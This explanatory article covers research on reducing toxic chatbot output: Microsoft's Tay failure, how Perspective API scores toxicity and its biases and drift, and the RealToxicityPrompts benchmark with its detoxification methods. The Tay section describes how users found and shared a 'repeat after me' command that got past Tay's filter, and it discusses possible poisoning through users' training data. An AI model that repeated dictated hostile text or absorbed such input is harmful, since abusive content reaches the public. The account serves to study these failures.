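# Reducing toxic output in open-domain chatbots: research since Microsoft's Tay and why public failures continued

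## Tay and the problem it set for chatbot developers

An open-domain chatbot is a program that converses on any subject, unlike one that handles a fixed task such as booking a flight. Because people can type anything to it, it can answer with insults, slurs and extremist statements. Researchers call such output toxic. Most define toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion, following the definition behind Perspective API, Google's text-scoring service. The best-known early failure is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on 23 March 2016 and withdrew about 16 hours later. Researchers have since published many methods for reducing toxic output, but companies have kept releasing chatbots that fail in public.

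### What Microsoft released

Microsoft's Technology and Research group and its Bing search team built Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24 and to study what the company called conversational understanding. They released it on Twitter and on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. Microsoft already ran a similar bot in China, XiaoIce, which had about 40 million users. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft's apology two days after the launch, research vice president Peter Lee described Tay as a first attempt to find out whether the idea would work in a very different culture.

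Microsoft disclosed little about how Tay worked. According to Tay's About page, quoted at launch in OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot*, its main source was anonymised public data that the team had "modeled, cleaned and filtered". Staff including improvisational comedians wrote further material. Tay could also store a simple profile of each user, with details such as nickname, favourite food and ZIP code, according to CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot*. Microsoft promised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, but never explained whether a user's messages altered the underlying model or only that user's profile. Much of the later argument about Tay depends on the answer.

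### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog, has the most detailed timeline, reconstructed from posts on 4chan, an anonymous message board with many trolls. The first thread about Tay on the board's politics section opened at 11:00. For almost six hours users baited the bot more or less at random, to little effect. At about 16:50 one of them stumbled on a command that made Tay post whatever followed the words "repeat after me" at the start of a message. Five minutes later another user posted instructions on 4chan.

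Tay had some protection. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* cited sources at Microsoft who said the bot had filters for vulgarity and the like, and Lee wrote of "a lot of filtering". Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, reported that the company had apparently set no automated filters on specific terms, which is hard to reconcile with either account. BuzzFeed News reproduced an exchange that helps explain the conflict. When a user tried to elicit an antisemitic remark, Tay declined to comment on such issues. The same user then sent the remark with "repeat after me" in front, and Tay posted it. The protection on replies that Tay composed evidently did not extend to text that users told it to repeat.

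Users dictated many of Tay's worst tweets, but not all of them. *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), a report in The Verge based on a search through Tay's more than 96,000 tweets, describes both kinds. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered, without dictation, that "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Within 15 hours, Tay had both called feminism a cancer and said it loved feminism. When a reporter for MIT Technology Review merely teased Tay about its abilities, it replied with a line about Taylor Swift and rape.

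Other replies fall in between. Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a university teaching case, describes a user who suggested to Tay that Jews were probably behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. Soon afterwards, Tay tweeted the claim as fact. Tay also had a game in which it circled a face in a photograph and added a caption from a small set of stock phrases. The captions were harmless on their own, but users made them offensive by sending Tay pictures of Hitler.

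No one has published a count of how many of Tay's replies were dictated by users and how many Tay composed itself. The record is now poor because Microsoft spent hours deleting tweets and later closed the account to outsiders, leaving only screenshots. Many of these omit the preceding message, as Exploring Possibility Space points out, so a reader can't tell whether a user dictated the reply.

Microsoft staff seem to have stepped in while the bot was still running. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) noted that Tay began to send nearly identical disapproving replies about Gamergate, a controversy over sexism in video gaming, after users had spent some time pushing it toward the opposite view. Just past midnight, Tay signed off with a tweet about needing sleep. Snopes reported that Microsoft accidentally switched it back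 on a week later and it spammed hundreds of followers. Its successor, Zo, ran until 2019 and shut down any conversation that touched on politics or religion, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019). This lowers the risk, but a bot that won't discuss those topics is no longer fully open-domain.

### Whether Microsoft should have foreseen it

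On the morning after the launch, Microsoft said only that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate and that it was making adjustments, in a statement printed by The Verge. In a later statement, quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline*, the company blamed "a coordinated effort by some users". In his apology, Lee took full responsibility, but maintained that the team had run user studies and stress tests and had prepared for many kinds of abuse. He said it had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", but did not say what the oversight was. He also argued that no developer can predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, often in public.

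Microsoft did expect trouble, at least in general terms. Lili Cheng, who ran the lab that developed Tay, told a reporter that month that "Tay is going to offend somebody". *Clippy's Back* (Bass, 2016) published the remark a week after the launch. Ingram recalls a precedent from 2015, when Gawker Media staff got a Coca-Cola bot to retweet passages of *Mein Kampf*.

The fullest criticism came from three computer ethicists, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*. They class Tay as learning software, meaning any program that changes itself in response to its interactions. Conventional software is fixed at release, so its developers can trace an error back to the code. The three argue that learning software always has a vulnerability of the kind Lee described because it keeps changing. In their view, developers can foresee unplanned behaviour even if they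 cannot foresee the particular attack, and not knowing what the program will do does not excuse releasing it. They ask for a controlled environment for the software's early learning, legal oversight like that of the boards that review experiments on people, openness about what the developers do not know, and more testing and filtering than ordinary software gets.

Their conclusion that the attack was foreseeable holds up better than their reason for it. The repeat command, the one weakness that appears in every account of Tay, doesn't depend on learning. A program that never changed after release would have posted the same tweets. The attack was foreseeable because Tay published users' words under its own name on a site with many people who would enjoy abusing that feature.

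Miller and colleagues' argument about monitoring does not depend on learning either. They contend that human monitoring in the first 24 hours was a professional minimum and would have kept all the offensive tweets from the public, which implies reading replies before they were posted. Tay posted 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, or about 100 a minute. A person who spends ten seconds on each can check six a minute, so about seventeen people working at once could have checked everything Tay posted on Twitter. Microsoft could have paid for that for a day, or it could have slowed the bot down, as the AI expert Azeem Azhar suggested at the time. It could hardly have done the same for XiaoIce's 40 million users. At that scale, either a program has to check the replies or the chatbot has to be reliable enough that they don't need checking.

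### How a language model produces a reply

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), given the text so far. To write a reply, the chatbot feeds the conversation into the model, draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws a marker for the end of the reply. *TayAndYou*, a blog post from the week of Tay's failure, illustrates this with Mark V. Shaney, a 1984 program that counted which words tended to follow which. After "once upon a", it would very probably pick "time". Current models replace the counts with a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters.

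If c is the conversation so far and the reply consists of the tokens w₁ to wₙ, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

P(w₁, …, wₙ | c) = P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | c, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The formula has no term for whether the reply is true or decent. An insult is probable if insults were common in similar places in the training text. Because c appears in every factor, a hostile message can make a hostile answer more likely.

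Developers set the parameters in stages. In pre-training, they run the model over a very large body of text, usually from the web, and adjust the parameters so that the token that came next in the text becomes more probable. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set, such as conversations in the tone the developer wants. A system prompt is a block of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. It changes no parameters, but it becomes part of c and so influences each reply. Chatbots of Tay's generation had hand-written rules where later ones have system prompts. *TayAndYou* makes an informed guess that Tay's model was a recurrent neural network, a common design at the time, that took in the preceding tweets and produced words until it reached an end marker.

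A classifier takes a text and returns either a label, such as safe or unsafe, or a score that the developer turns into a label by choosing a cut-off. Developers train it on examples that people have labelled. They can run it on the user's messages, on the chatbot's replies before they are sent, or on the chatbot's training text before it is used.

### How to score a classifier

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 messages, of which 100 are unsafe. A classifier flags 120 messages, and 80 of those really are unsafe. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are right, is 80 out of 120, or 67%. Its recall, the share of unsafe messages that it catches, is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The F1 score combines the two:

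F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here F1 is 0.73, or 73 on the scale of 0 to 100 that many papers use. Researchers who compute it for the unsafe class, as here, call it unsafe F1. They prefer it to plain accuracy because a classifier that never flags anything would classify 900 of these 1,000 messages correctly, yet have a recall of zero. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. Lowering the cut-off usually raises recall but reduces precision, so more harmless messages get blocked.

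F1 also depends on how much of the test set is unsafe. If only 10 of 1,000 messages were unsafe, the same classifier would still catch 80% of them, or 8, and still flag about 4.4% of the harmless ones, or 44. Precision would drop to 15% and F1 to about 26. A high score on a test set with a lot of abuse is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms ordinary users would meet.

### Four routes to an offensive reply

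A chatbot can arrive at an offensive reply in four ways, and they call for different repairs.

The offensive material may come from the training text. *TayAndYou* argues that this happened with Tay, because many of the tweets that drew attention, witty or offensive, were nearly exact copies of old ones, and one apparently clever answer duplicated a reply from a month earlier. If so, Microsoft's cleaning and filtering had missed a good deal. The Gervais tweet is also consistent with this explanation. No user supplied the link between Hitler and atheism, but a model that combines words that appear in similar contexts can produce it in response to a question with no malicious intent.

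A chatbot may produce toxic output by copying or agreeing with what a user says. The crudest case is a user telling it to "repeat after me". A language model can do this without such a command, because the user's words are already in its context and conversations often continue with agreement. Agreement is also harder to detect than copying. While users were pressing Tay to support Gamergate, it answered one of them "i think i do", which a filter would not flag if it checked only the reply.

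The chatbot may pick up toxic material after release, by training on what users send. This is the popular explanation of Tay. *Tay Poisoning*, an entry in PromptRiskDB's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, says trolls skewed Tay's training data until it repeated their language to innocent users, and IEEE Spectrum gives the Gervais tweet as an example. The evidence is thin. The original training text could explain that tweet just as easily, and *TayAndYou* raises the possibility that Tay did no learning after launch. The blog Exploring Possibility Space at first asserted that phrases users dictated to Tay had entered its language system, then withdrew the claim because its author could find no case of Tay reusing one later. Microsoft could settle the matter, but has said only that some replies were inappropriate "as it learns". Chatbots can become toxic this way, however. Exploring Possibility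 Space also quotes a developer whose own chatbot turned racist within a day or two of going live, and who used the logs to trace the change to one particularly vitriolic user.

Finally, the developer's instructions may lead to offensive replies. A system prompt that asks for a provocative character, or tells the model not to avoid giving offence, makes such replies more likely in every conversation, even with users who don't want them. xAI traced the antisemitic posts its chatbot Grok made in July 2025 to instructions like these. Microsoft advertised Tay as having "zero chill", though no evidence connects that persona to the worst tweets. Cleaner training text gives limited protection because developers add these instructions after training and can change them in minutes.

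## How Perspective API scores text for toxicity, and what replaces it

A program that checks a chatbot's replies needs a way to score text, and for most of the past decade researchers have used Perspective API. An API (application programming interface) lets one program use another. In this case, a developer's program sends text to Perspective over the internet and gets back a score. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched Perspective in 2017 to help publishers moderate readers' comments. Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, gave the example of The New York Times, whose staff read about 11,000 comments a day before publishing them and could open only about a tenth of its articles to comments.

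Perspective was free, returned a score in about a tenth of a second and at its peak handled 500 million requests a day. Researchers soon applied it to text other than reader comments. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveys 241 papers that use or study the service. Of these, 61 use it to evaluate language models and 29 use it to filter their training text. Jigsaw will close the service on 31 December 2026.

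### From a comment to a score

Perspective is a classifier of the kind described above, so Jigsaw needed labelled examples. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) reconstructs how it got them. Crowd workers, whom an online platform pays for small tasks, rated comments on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". They saw each comment without the conversation around it. Rieder and Skop report that at least ten people rated each comment, but *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) gives the number as three to ten. It also reports that the label was the share of raters who called the comment toxic, so a comment that six out of ten raters called toxic was labelled 0.6. Jigsaw has published some of its data, including about 2 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that shut down in 2017, and about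 160,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which 5,000 crowd workers rated.

The model learns to predict the label from the text. The first version counted words. A later one turned each word into a list of numbers, with similar lists for words with similar meanings, and fed the lists into a neural network. *A New Generation of Perspective API* describes the most recent design, a single model for many languages. It works on characters instead of a fixed vocabulary, which helps it handle emoji and messages that mix languages.

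The service gives each text a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and separate scores for other attributes. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit language. Most research uses the toxicity score alone. A higher score means that the model is more confident that a comment is toxic, not that the comment is more vicious.

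Users have to choose a threshold above which they treat a text as toxic, and their choices vary. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), a test of how language models continue sentences from the web, used 0.5. *Digital Guardians* (2025), a study of German newspaper comments, cites advice from Perspective's documentation to use 0.7 to 0.9 for research. The choice can greatly change a result. *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (Vidgen, Staton and colleagues, 2020) scored tweets sent to candidates before the UK's 2017 general election. Ten tweets sent to one candidate, Ivan Lewis, counted as toxic at a threshold of 0.7, but only two did at 0.8.

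People also differ in what they want filtered. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports a survey of 17,280 Americans who rated comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. With one threshold for everybody, Perspective was 37% accurate at predicting which comments a participant would rather not see. With a threshold fitted to each participant, its accuracy averaged 68%. A chatbot could in principle use such personal settings when it talks to one person at a time, but not when it posts in public, as Tay did.

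Jigsaw intended the scores to assist human moderators and discouraged fully automated moderation because such models always make some mistakes. A chatbot has to answer within seconds, which leaves no time for a moderator to review each reply. Developers who let Perspective block replies by itself are going against Jigsaw's advice.

### The raters' instructions

Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude, or something similar, and likely to drive people away. Crowd workers received a looser definition, which covered comments that were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and also any that seemed "somewhat likely" to drive someone out of the conversation or discourage them from giving their views. Hartmann and colleagues point out that under this wording either condition was enough. A rater could mark a blunt "that's nonsense" as toxic even though nobody would leave over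 it, or a courteous argument that some group of people should not be allowed to vote.

The raters' labels, and therefore the scores, cover more than the definition most papers quote. This matters less to a developer who wants a cautious filter than to a researcher who quotes that definition when reporting that a model is toxic 10% of the time.

It is uncertain whether toxic comments drive people away, as Jigsaw assumes. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. This suggests that the effect depends on the reader as well as the text. It doesn't refute Jigsaw's premise, because someone can keep reading a quarrel after they stop taking part in it.

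### What a score of 0.9 means

According to Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 out of 10 people would find it toxic. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) repeats this interpretation. Gehman and colleagues also treat the score as a probability, on the grounds that Jigsaw calibrates the model by isotonic regression. This method takes texts with known labels, checks what share of them is toxic at each level of the model's raw output, and fits a curve that never falls as the output rises. After this calibration, 90% of the texts that score 0.9 should be toxic.

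That holds only for texts like those in the calibration set. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set that was half toxic and half harmless, and almost no real stream of messages looks like that. Let s be the score and r the share of toxic messages in the stream. If the toxic messages resemble those in Jigsaw's set, and so do the harmless ones, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a message with score s is toxic:

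P = s × r / (s × r + (1 − s) × (1 − r))

On the half-toxic set, r is 0.5 and P equals s. If instead 1 message in 100 is toxic, a score of 0.9 still means the text is nine times as typical of toxic messages as of harmless ones, but harmless messages are 99 times as common. The odds that it is toxic are 9 to 99, so P is 9/108, or about 8%.

| Score | Half of messages toxic | 1 in 10 toxic | 1 in 100 toxic |
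|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 21% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 92% | 50% |

Vidgen and colleagues found a gap of this kind. They drew 1,000 of the election tweets, spread evenly over the range of scores, and had five trained annotators label them without seeing the scores. A tweet that scored 0.7 had a probability of only about 0.2 of being judged toxic. The formula would give the same result if one tweet in ten had been toxic. Part of the gap could also come from annotators being strict about what counts as toxic, because the five disagreed widely. One found 12 toxic tweets in the 1,000 and another found 103.

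Perspective did much better at ranking the same tweets. A randomly chosen toxic tweet from the sample scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 90% of the time. The scores are therefore useful for ordering messages, such as deciding which ones a moderator reads first, but unreliable for estimating how much text is toxic. Research on chatbots mostly needs those estimates. If a chatbot is usually polite, many of its replies that score above 0.5 will be harmless, and the harmless share of those replies grows as the chatbot produces less toxic text.

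Some evidence also suggests that the scores fit machine-written text less well. Three of the *RealToxicityPrompts* researchers judged 100 web documents and agreed with Perspective on 88%. On 100 texts from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, they agreed on 80%. The samples are small, but they resemble a chatbot's output more than newspaper comments do.

### Which texts it gets wrong

Many of Perspective's errors come from single words. Attacks on minorities often name the group, and most comments in the original training data that mentioned a race, religion or gender were labeled toxic, according to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, so the model learned to treat the names as signs of toxicity. In a slide presentation, Jigsaw gave the example of a naively trained model that scored "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" at 0.82.

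To fix this, Jigsaw listed 51 identity terms and added Wikipedia articles containing them to the training data as harmless text, until no term was disproportionately common in toxic comments. This worked for the listed terms on Jigsaw's own tests, but the problem persisted. Ghosh, Baker and colleagues (2021) found in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* that "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74, while "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17. A prayer for suffering Muslims scored 0.67, but only 0.36 with "people" in place of "muslims".

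The same study found that Perspective missed abuse in Hindi. A sentence with an English obscenity scored 0.97, but the same sentence with the equivalent Hindi word scored 0.10. Jigsaw has since added Hindi and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, to Perspective's supported languages, so that error may be gone. But Perspective can also score supported languages inconsistently. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) tested German, which Perspective had supported for years, by translating German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scoring both versions. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English, and a moderator applying the same threshold to both would on average have removed four times as many tweets in German.

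Perspective also over-flags African-American English, as do classifiers built by academic researchers. Hartmann and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot determine the cause, because Jigsaw never documented who the raters were or exactly how they worked. The raters may have misread the dialect, their instructions may have been misleading, or the training comments may have been unrepresentative.

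Swearing also causes false alarms. In the American survey, every rater found "holy shit, you are perfect!" harmless, but Perspective scored it 0.83. Of the 100 comments that Perspective overrated most, 82 contained profanity that the raters did not mind. Participants agreed with only about half of its scores of 0.9 or more. This exaggerates the problem for ordinary text because the researchers deliberately chose many comments on which people disagree. Small changes in spelling could also make Perspective score toxic text too low. An obscenity run together with the words around it scored 0.21, but 0.93 once the researchers put the spaces back.

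Errors that come from meaning are harder to fix. Hartmann and colleagues cite research that found Perspective detects antisemitism only at a very basic level, and Nogara and colleagues report that adding well-known antisemitic code words to a message can lower its score substantially. Other companies' tools make similar errors. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. All five missed implicit hate, which relies on coded messages, and over-flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that argue against hate. In an earlier test, reported in VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily*, Perspective correctly classified at most 18.4% of denunciations that quote or refer to hate speech, and recognised 66% of hate speech containing a slur.

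A filter with these faults can stop a chatbot from mentioning a gay film festival and let through a coded antisemitic remark. Because it scores each text alone, it also cannot catch agreement such as Tay's "i think i do". Supplying the conversation may not be enough to fix this. Jigsaw's researchers found that people change some of their judgements when they see the preceding comment, but that classifiers given that comment did not get more accurate, which surprised the researchers.

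### Scores that changed without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, with good reason, since slurs and coded language change. But users could not stay on an old version, and Jigsaw said it could not announce every update. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect of retraining by rescoring old texts.

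They first rescored the roughly 100,000 prompts (sentence openings) in *RealToxicityPrompts*, which Gehman and colleagues had scored by September 2020. By February 2023, the number that Perspective rated above 0.5 had fallen by 49% according to the paper's text, though the counts in its table, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%. About 10,000 prompts had gone from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had gone the other way. The sentences had not changed, and the counts do not show which version of Perspective was closer to human judgement.

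Pozzobon and colleagues then rescored the text from HELM, a Stanford University benchmark that had ranked 37 language models, partly by the share of their output that Perspective scored as toxic. HELM had been running for about six months, and its maintainers had scored each model when they added it, so the ranking mixed results from different versions of Perspective. Rescoring changed the toxic share for 13 models, which led to 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place when its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The models with the least toxic output hardly moved.

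The drift matters most when researchers propose a way to make models less toxic, because they often score their own method's output but copy the figures for older methods from earlier papers. If Perspective has become more lenient in between, the new method looks better than it is. One such method, UDDIA, had appeared only months earlier, yet its average worst-case score fell from 33.2% to 23.6% when the same text was rescored. An improvement of ten percentage points over copied figures is therefore weak evidence that the new method is better. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish their models' outputs, record the date of scoring and rescore every text they compare.

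### One tool for labelling, filtering and grading

Perspective's errors did more harm because researchers and developers often didn't check the results with a different tool. Researchers used its scores to label data for new classifiers, then measured those classifiers by their agreement with Perspective. Developers used it to delete toxic documents from training text, as Google and DeepMind have both reported doing, and other researchers used it to evaluate language models. Some methods for steering a model away from toxic output were trained on Perspective's labels and then evaluated with Perspective.

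Perspective can give a harmless sentence in African-American English a high toxicity score. A developer who uses Perspective to filter training text then deletes that sentence and many others like it, so the model learns less of the dialect. If the developer also uses Perspective to grade the model, the grade won't reveal this loss. The loss may even improve the grade, because a model that avoids the dialect triggers fewer false alarms. Perspective can also give a coded insult a low score, so the insult stays in the training text and counts as clean when the model repeats it.

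Hartmann and colleagues call this amplification because the second use of the tool confirms the error of the first. The mechanism is plausible and its parts are well documented, but Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the whole loop is qualitative, so how much it has distorted published results is unknown. Such results can still be useful, because a method that greatly lowers Perspective's scores probably does remove a lot of open insults and swearing, which Perspective detects fairly well. Only human judges, or a scorer developed independently of Perspective, can show whether the method also reduced other toxic output.

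### After 31 December 2026

In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and that there is "less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area". It is offering no help with moving to another service. Once Perspective is gone, researchers can no longer follow the advice to rescore old outputs, and a new model's results will not be comparable with a decade of published ones. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which they collected between May and August 2026. Researchers can use the archive to compare future scorers with Perspective, but only on those texts.

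Detoxify, from the company Unitary, is the most widely used open alternative. Researchers can download the model and keep using the same version, so it can't change without their knowledge. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, its scores had a correlation of 0.85 with Perspective's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This helps researchers who want continuity, but it is weak evidence of accuracy because Unitary trained Detoxify on data from three public competitions that Jigsaw had organised. Detoxify therefore reproduces Jigsaw's idea of toxicity and many of the raters' mistakes. Its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent, and that it may be biased against vulnerable minorities. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen.

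Like Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free service that runs on its provider's computers. It sorts text into thirteen fixed categories and gives no overall toxicity score, so researchers who need one have used the highest category score, which had a correlation of 0.72 with Perspective. *Lost in Moderation* found that the endpoint performed slightly better than most of its competitors but, like them, missed implicit hate. Its main drawback for measurement is that OpenAI can change the model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest" at any time, so researchers who switched from Perspective would still depend on one company's decisions.

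Llama Guard, from Meta, and ShieldGemma, from Google, are guard models, which are language models that classify a text according to rules supplied with it. Developers mainly use them as safeguards in finished products. They are also useful for measurement because anyone can download and keep a fixed version, and the rules can specify whose speech is being judged and what counts as an attack. The rules are also a weakness, because two teams that give the same model different rules are measuring different things. Researchers have so far been no more careful to record their prompts than Jigsaw was to record its versions. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier has both a fixed version and a clear statement of what it measures and where that stops applying.

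Until one does, they recommend human labels where possible, and otherwise open models with the version, settings and prompt recorded. Researchers also need to check any scorer against the kind of text they plan to use it on. In Vidgen and colleagues' procedure, which is practical for most projects, researchers score the messages, have people label a sample spread evenly over the range of scores, and fit a curve that converts scores to probabilities. On tweets not used to fit the curve, this cut the average squared error of Perspective's probabilities from 0.25 to 0.06. Answering 50% every time would give an error of 0.25. The benefit of further labels was levelling off by 1,000 tweets.

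## Measuring and reducing toxicity in the underlying language model

An output filter has less to catch if the language model behind the chatbot rarely writes anything toxic. Since 2020, researchers have mostly measured this with RealToxicityPrompts, a test in which a model is given the first half of a sentence and Perspective is used to score what it writes next. Gehman and colleagues built the test and used it to compare several ways of making a model less toxic. Their figures are for GPT-2 and other models that are long out of date, but later researchers have kept using the same methods and found the same side effects.

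### How the benchmark works

The sentences come from OpenWebText, a collection of about 8 million English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Because a random sample would have contained few toxic sentences, Gehman and colleagues scored the sentences with Perspective and drew 25,000 from each quarter of its 0-to-1 toxicity scale. They cut each sentence in half, kept the first half as the prompt, and scored the two halves separately. About 22,000 prompts score 0.5 or more, and the other 77,000 count as non-toxic.

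The model continues each prompt 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens each time. The continuations differ because the program draws each token at random.

At least 27,000 of the harmless prompts, more than a third, come from toxic sentences, because half of the 100,000 sentences were toxic as a whole but only 22,000 had a toxic first half. *GLaM* (2021), Google's report on a language model of that name, notes that the original human endings of harmless prompts are relatively toxic for this reason. A model that continues these prompts as the original writers did will produce more toxic text than it would from typical web pages. The benchmark is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't measure how often users will encounter toxic text.

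### The two metrics

Let sᵢⱼ be the Perspective score of the j-th continuation of prompt i, and let N be the number of prompts. The benchmark reports two numbers:

Expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

Toxicity probability = (1/N) × Σᵢ [maxⱼ sᵢⱼ ≥ 0.5]

The square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 if not. The first metric is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. The second is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

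GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48 on harmless prompts, compared with 0.75 and 0.88 on toxic prompts. GPT-3, which has over a thousand times as many parameters as the GPT-2 version tested, scored 0.50 on harmless prompts, so size alone made little difference.

A toxicity probability of 0.48 doesn't mean that half of GPT-2's output was toxic. Suppose that every harmless prompt had the same chance p of producing a toxic continuation on each try. The chance of at least one in 25 tries is then

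1 − (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.48, so p = 1 − 0.52^(1/25) ≈ 0.026

or about 2.6% of continuations. Real prompts are not all alike, and the more they differ, the higher the average rate behind the same 0.48. In the extreme case, 48% of prompts would always produce toxic text and the rest never would, which makes the average 48%. The figure of 2.6% is therefore a minimum.

### Five remedies for GPT-2

Two of the remedies train the model further. In the simpler one, Gehman and colleagues continued training GPT-2 on about 150,000 web documents, the 2% that Perspective scored as least toxic. In the other, they put a toxic or non-toxic marker in front of each training document so that the model would associate each marker with that kind of text. They then put the non-toxic marker, known as a control token, in front of every prompt.

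The other three change how the program picks tokens without changing its parameters. A banned-word list sets the probability of almost every swearword or slur on the list to zero. Vocabulary shifting first learns how strongly each token is associated with toxic text, then raises the probability of the less toxic tokens at every step.

The last method, PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models), uses a small classifier that predicts toxicity from the numbers the language model computes internally as it generates text. Before each token, PPLM calculates a small change to those numbers that would lower the predicted toxicity, applies it, and repeats this ten times. PPLM is too slow for a chatbot because it took 14 seconds per output, while plain GPT-2 took 0.2 seconds.

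The table gives the toxicity probability for each method. The last column shows the minimum rate per continuation, calculated as above from the figure for harmless prompts.

| Method | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts | Minimum rate per continuation, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.88 | 2.6% |
| Control tokens | 0.44 | 0.84 | 2.3% |
| Banned-word list | 0.43 | 0.81 | 2.2% |
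| Vocabulary shifting | 0.39 | 0.80 | 2.0% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.23 | 0.59 | 1.0% |
| PPLM | 0.17 | 0.49 | 1.8% |

PPLM has the best published score, but the comparison is unfair. Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt for it instead of 25 because it was so slow, which gave it fewer chances to produce a toxic one. With 25 continuations, its score would be between 0.17 and 0.37, depending on how much the prompts differ. They also ran it on a larger version of GPT-2 and let it choose only among the ten most likely tokens at each step. Further training, which scored 0.23, may well have been the better method, and it doesn't slow down replies.

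The banned-word list did little to reduce toxicity because a model can insult people without using any listed word. The list also can't distinguish using a slur from reporting that someone used one.

Every method left some toxic output. For 327 prompts, every model, with or without a remedy, produced at least one continuation that scored 0.9 or more for toxicity. Counting only the untreated models, the number was 1,225. Most of these prompts were toxic themselves. The harmless ones often contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of".

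Gehman and colleagues traced the problem to the training text. They estimated that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training text scored 0.5 or more for toxicity on Perspective, even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive Reddit forums. At least 40,000 documents had appeared on r/The_Donald, which Reddit later restricted, and 4,000 on r/WhiteRights, which it banned. Perspective's scores are unreliable for estimating such percentages, but an experiment supports the explanation. GPT-2's toxicity probability on harmless prompts was 0.77 after further training on the most toxic documents, compared with 0.48 after further training on the least toxic.

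### Filtering the text before training

Instead of using further training to undo what a model has learned, developers can remove toxic documents before training starts. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind tested this approach in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text that had already been partly cleaned using a word list. They trained three more models on versions of C4 without the documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 on Perspective. These cut-offs are far stricter than the 0.7 to 0.9 recommended in Perspective's documentation, and the strictest removed 78% of the documents.

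They also built an output filter. The model writes a continuation, and a separate classifier scores its toxicity. If the score is below 0.01, the program keeps the continuation. Otherwise the model tries again, up to four attempts in all. If all four fail, the program returns the lowest-scoring one. The team avoided filtering with Perspective because they were also using it to grade the results. But they trained their classifier on Jigsaw's Civil Comments data, so the classifier probably shares some of Perspective's errors.

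| Method | Documents kept | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Training filter at 0.2 | 85% | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Training filter at 0.1 | 57% | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Training filter at 0.05 | 22% | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Output filter alone | 100% | 0.05 | 0.31 |
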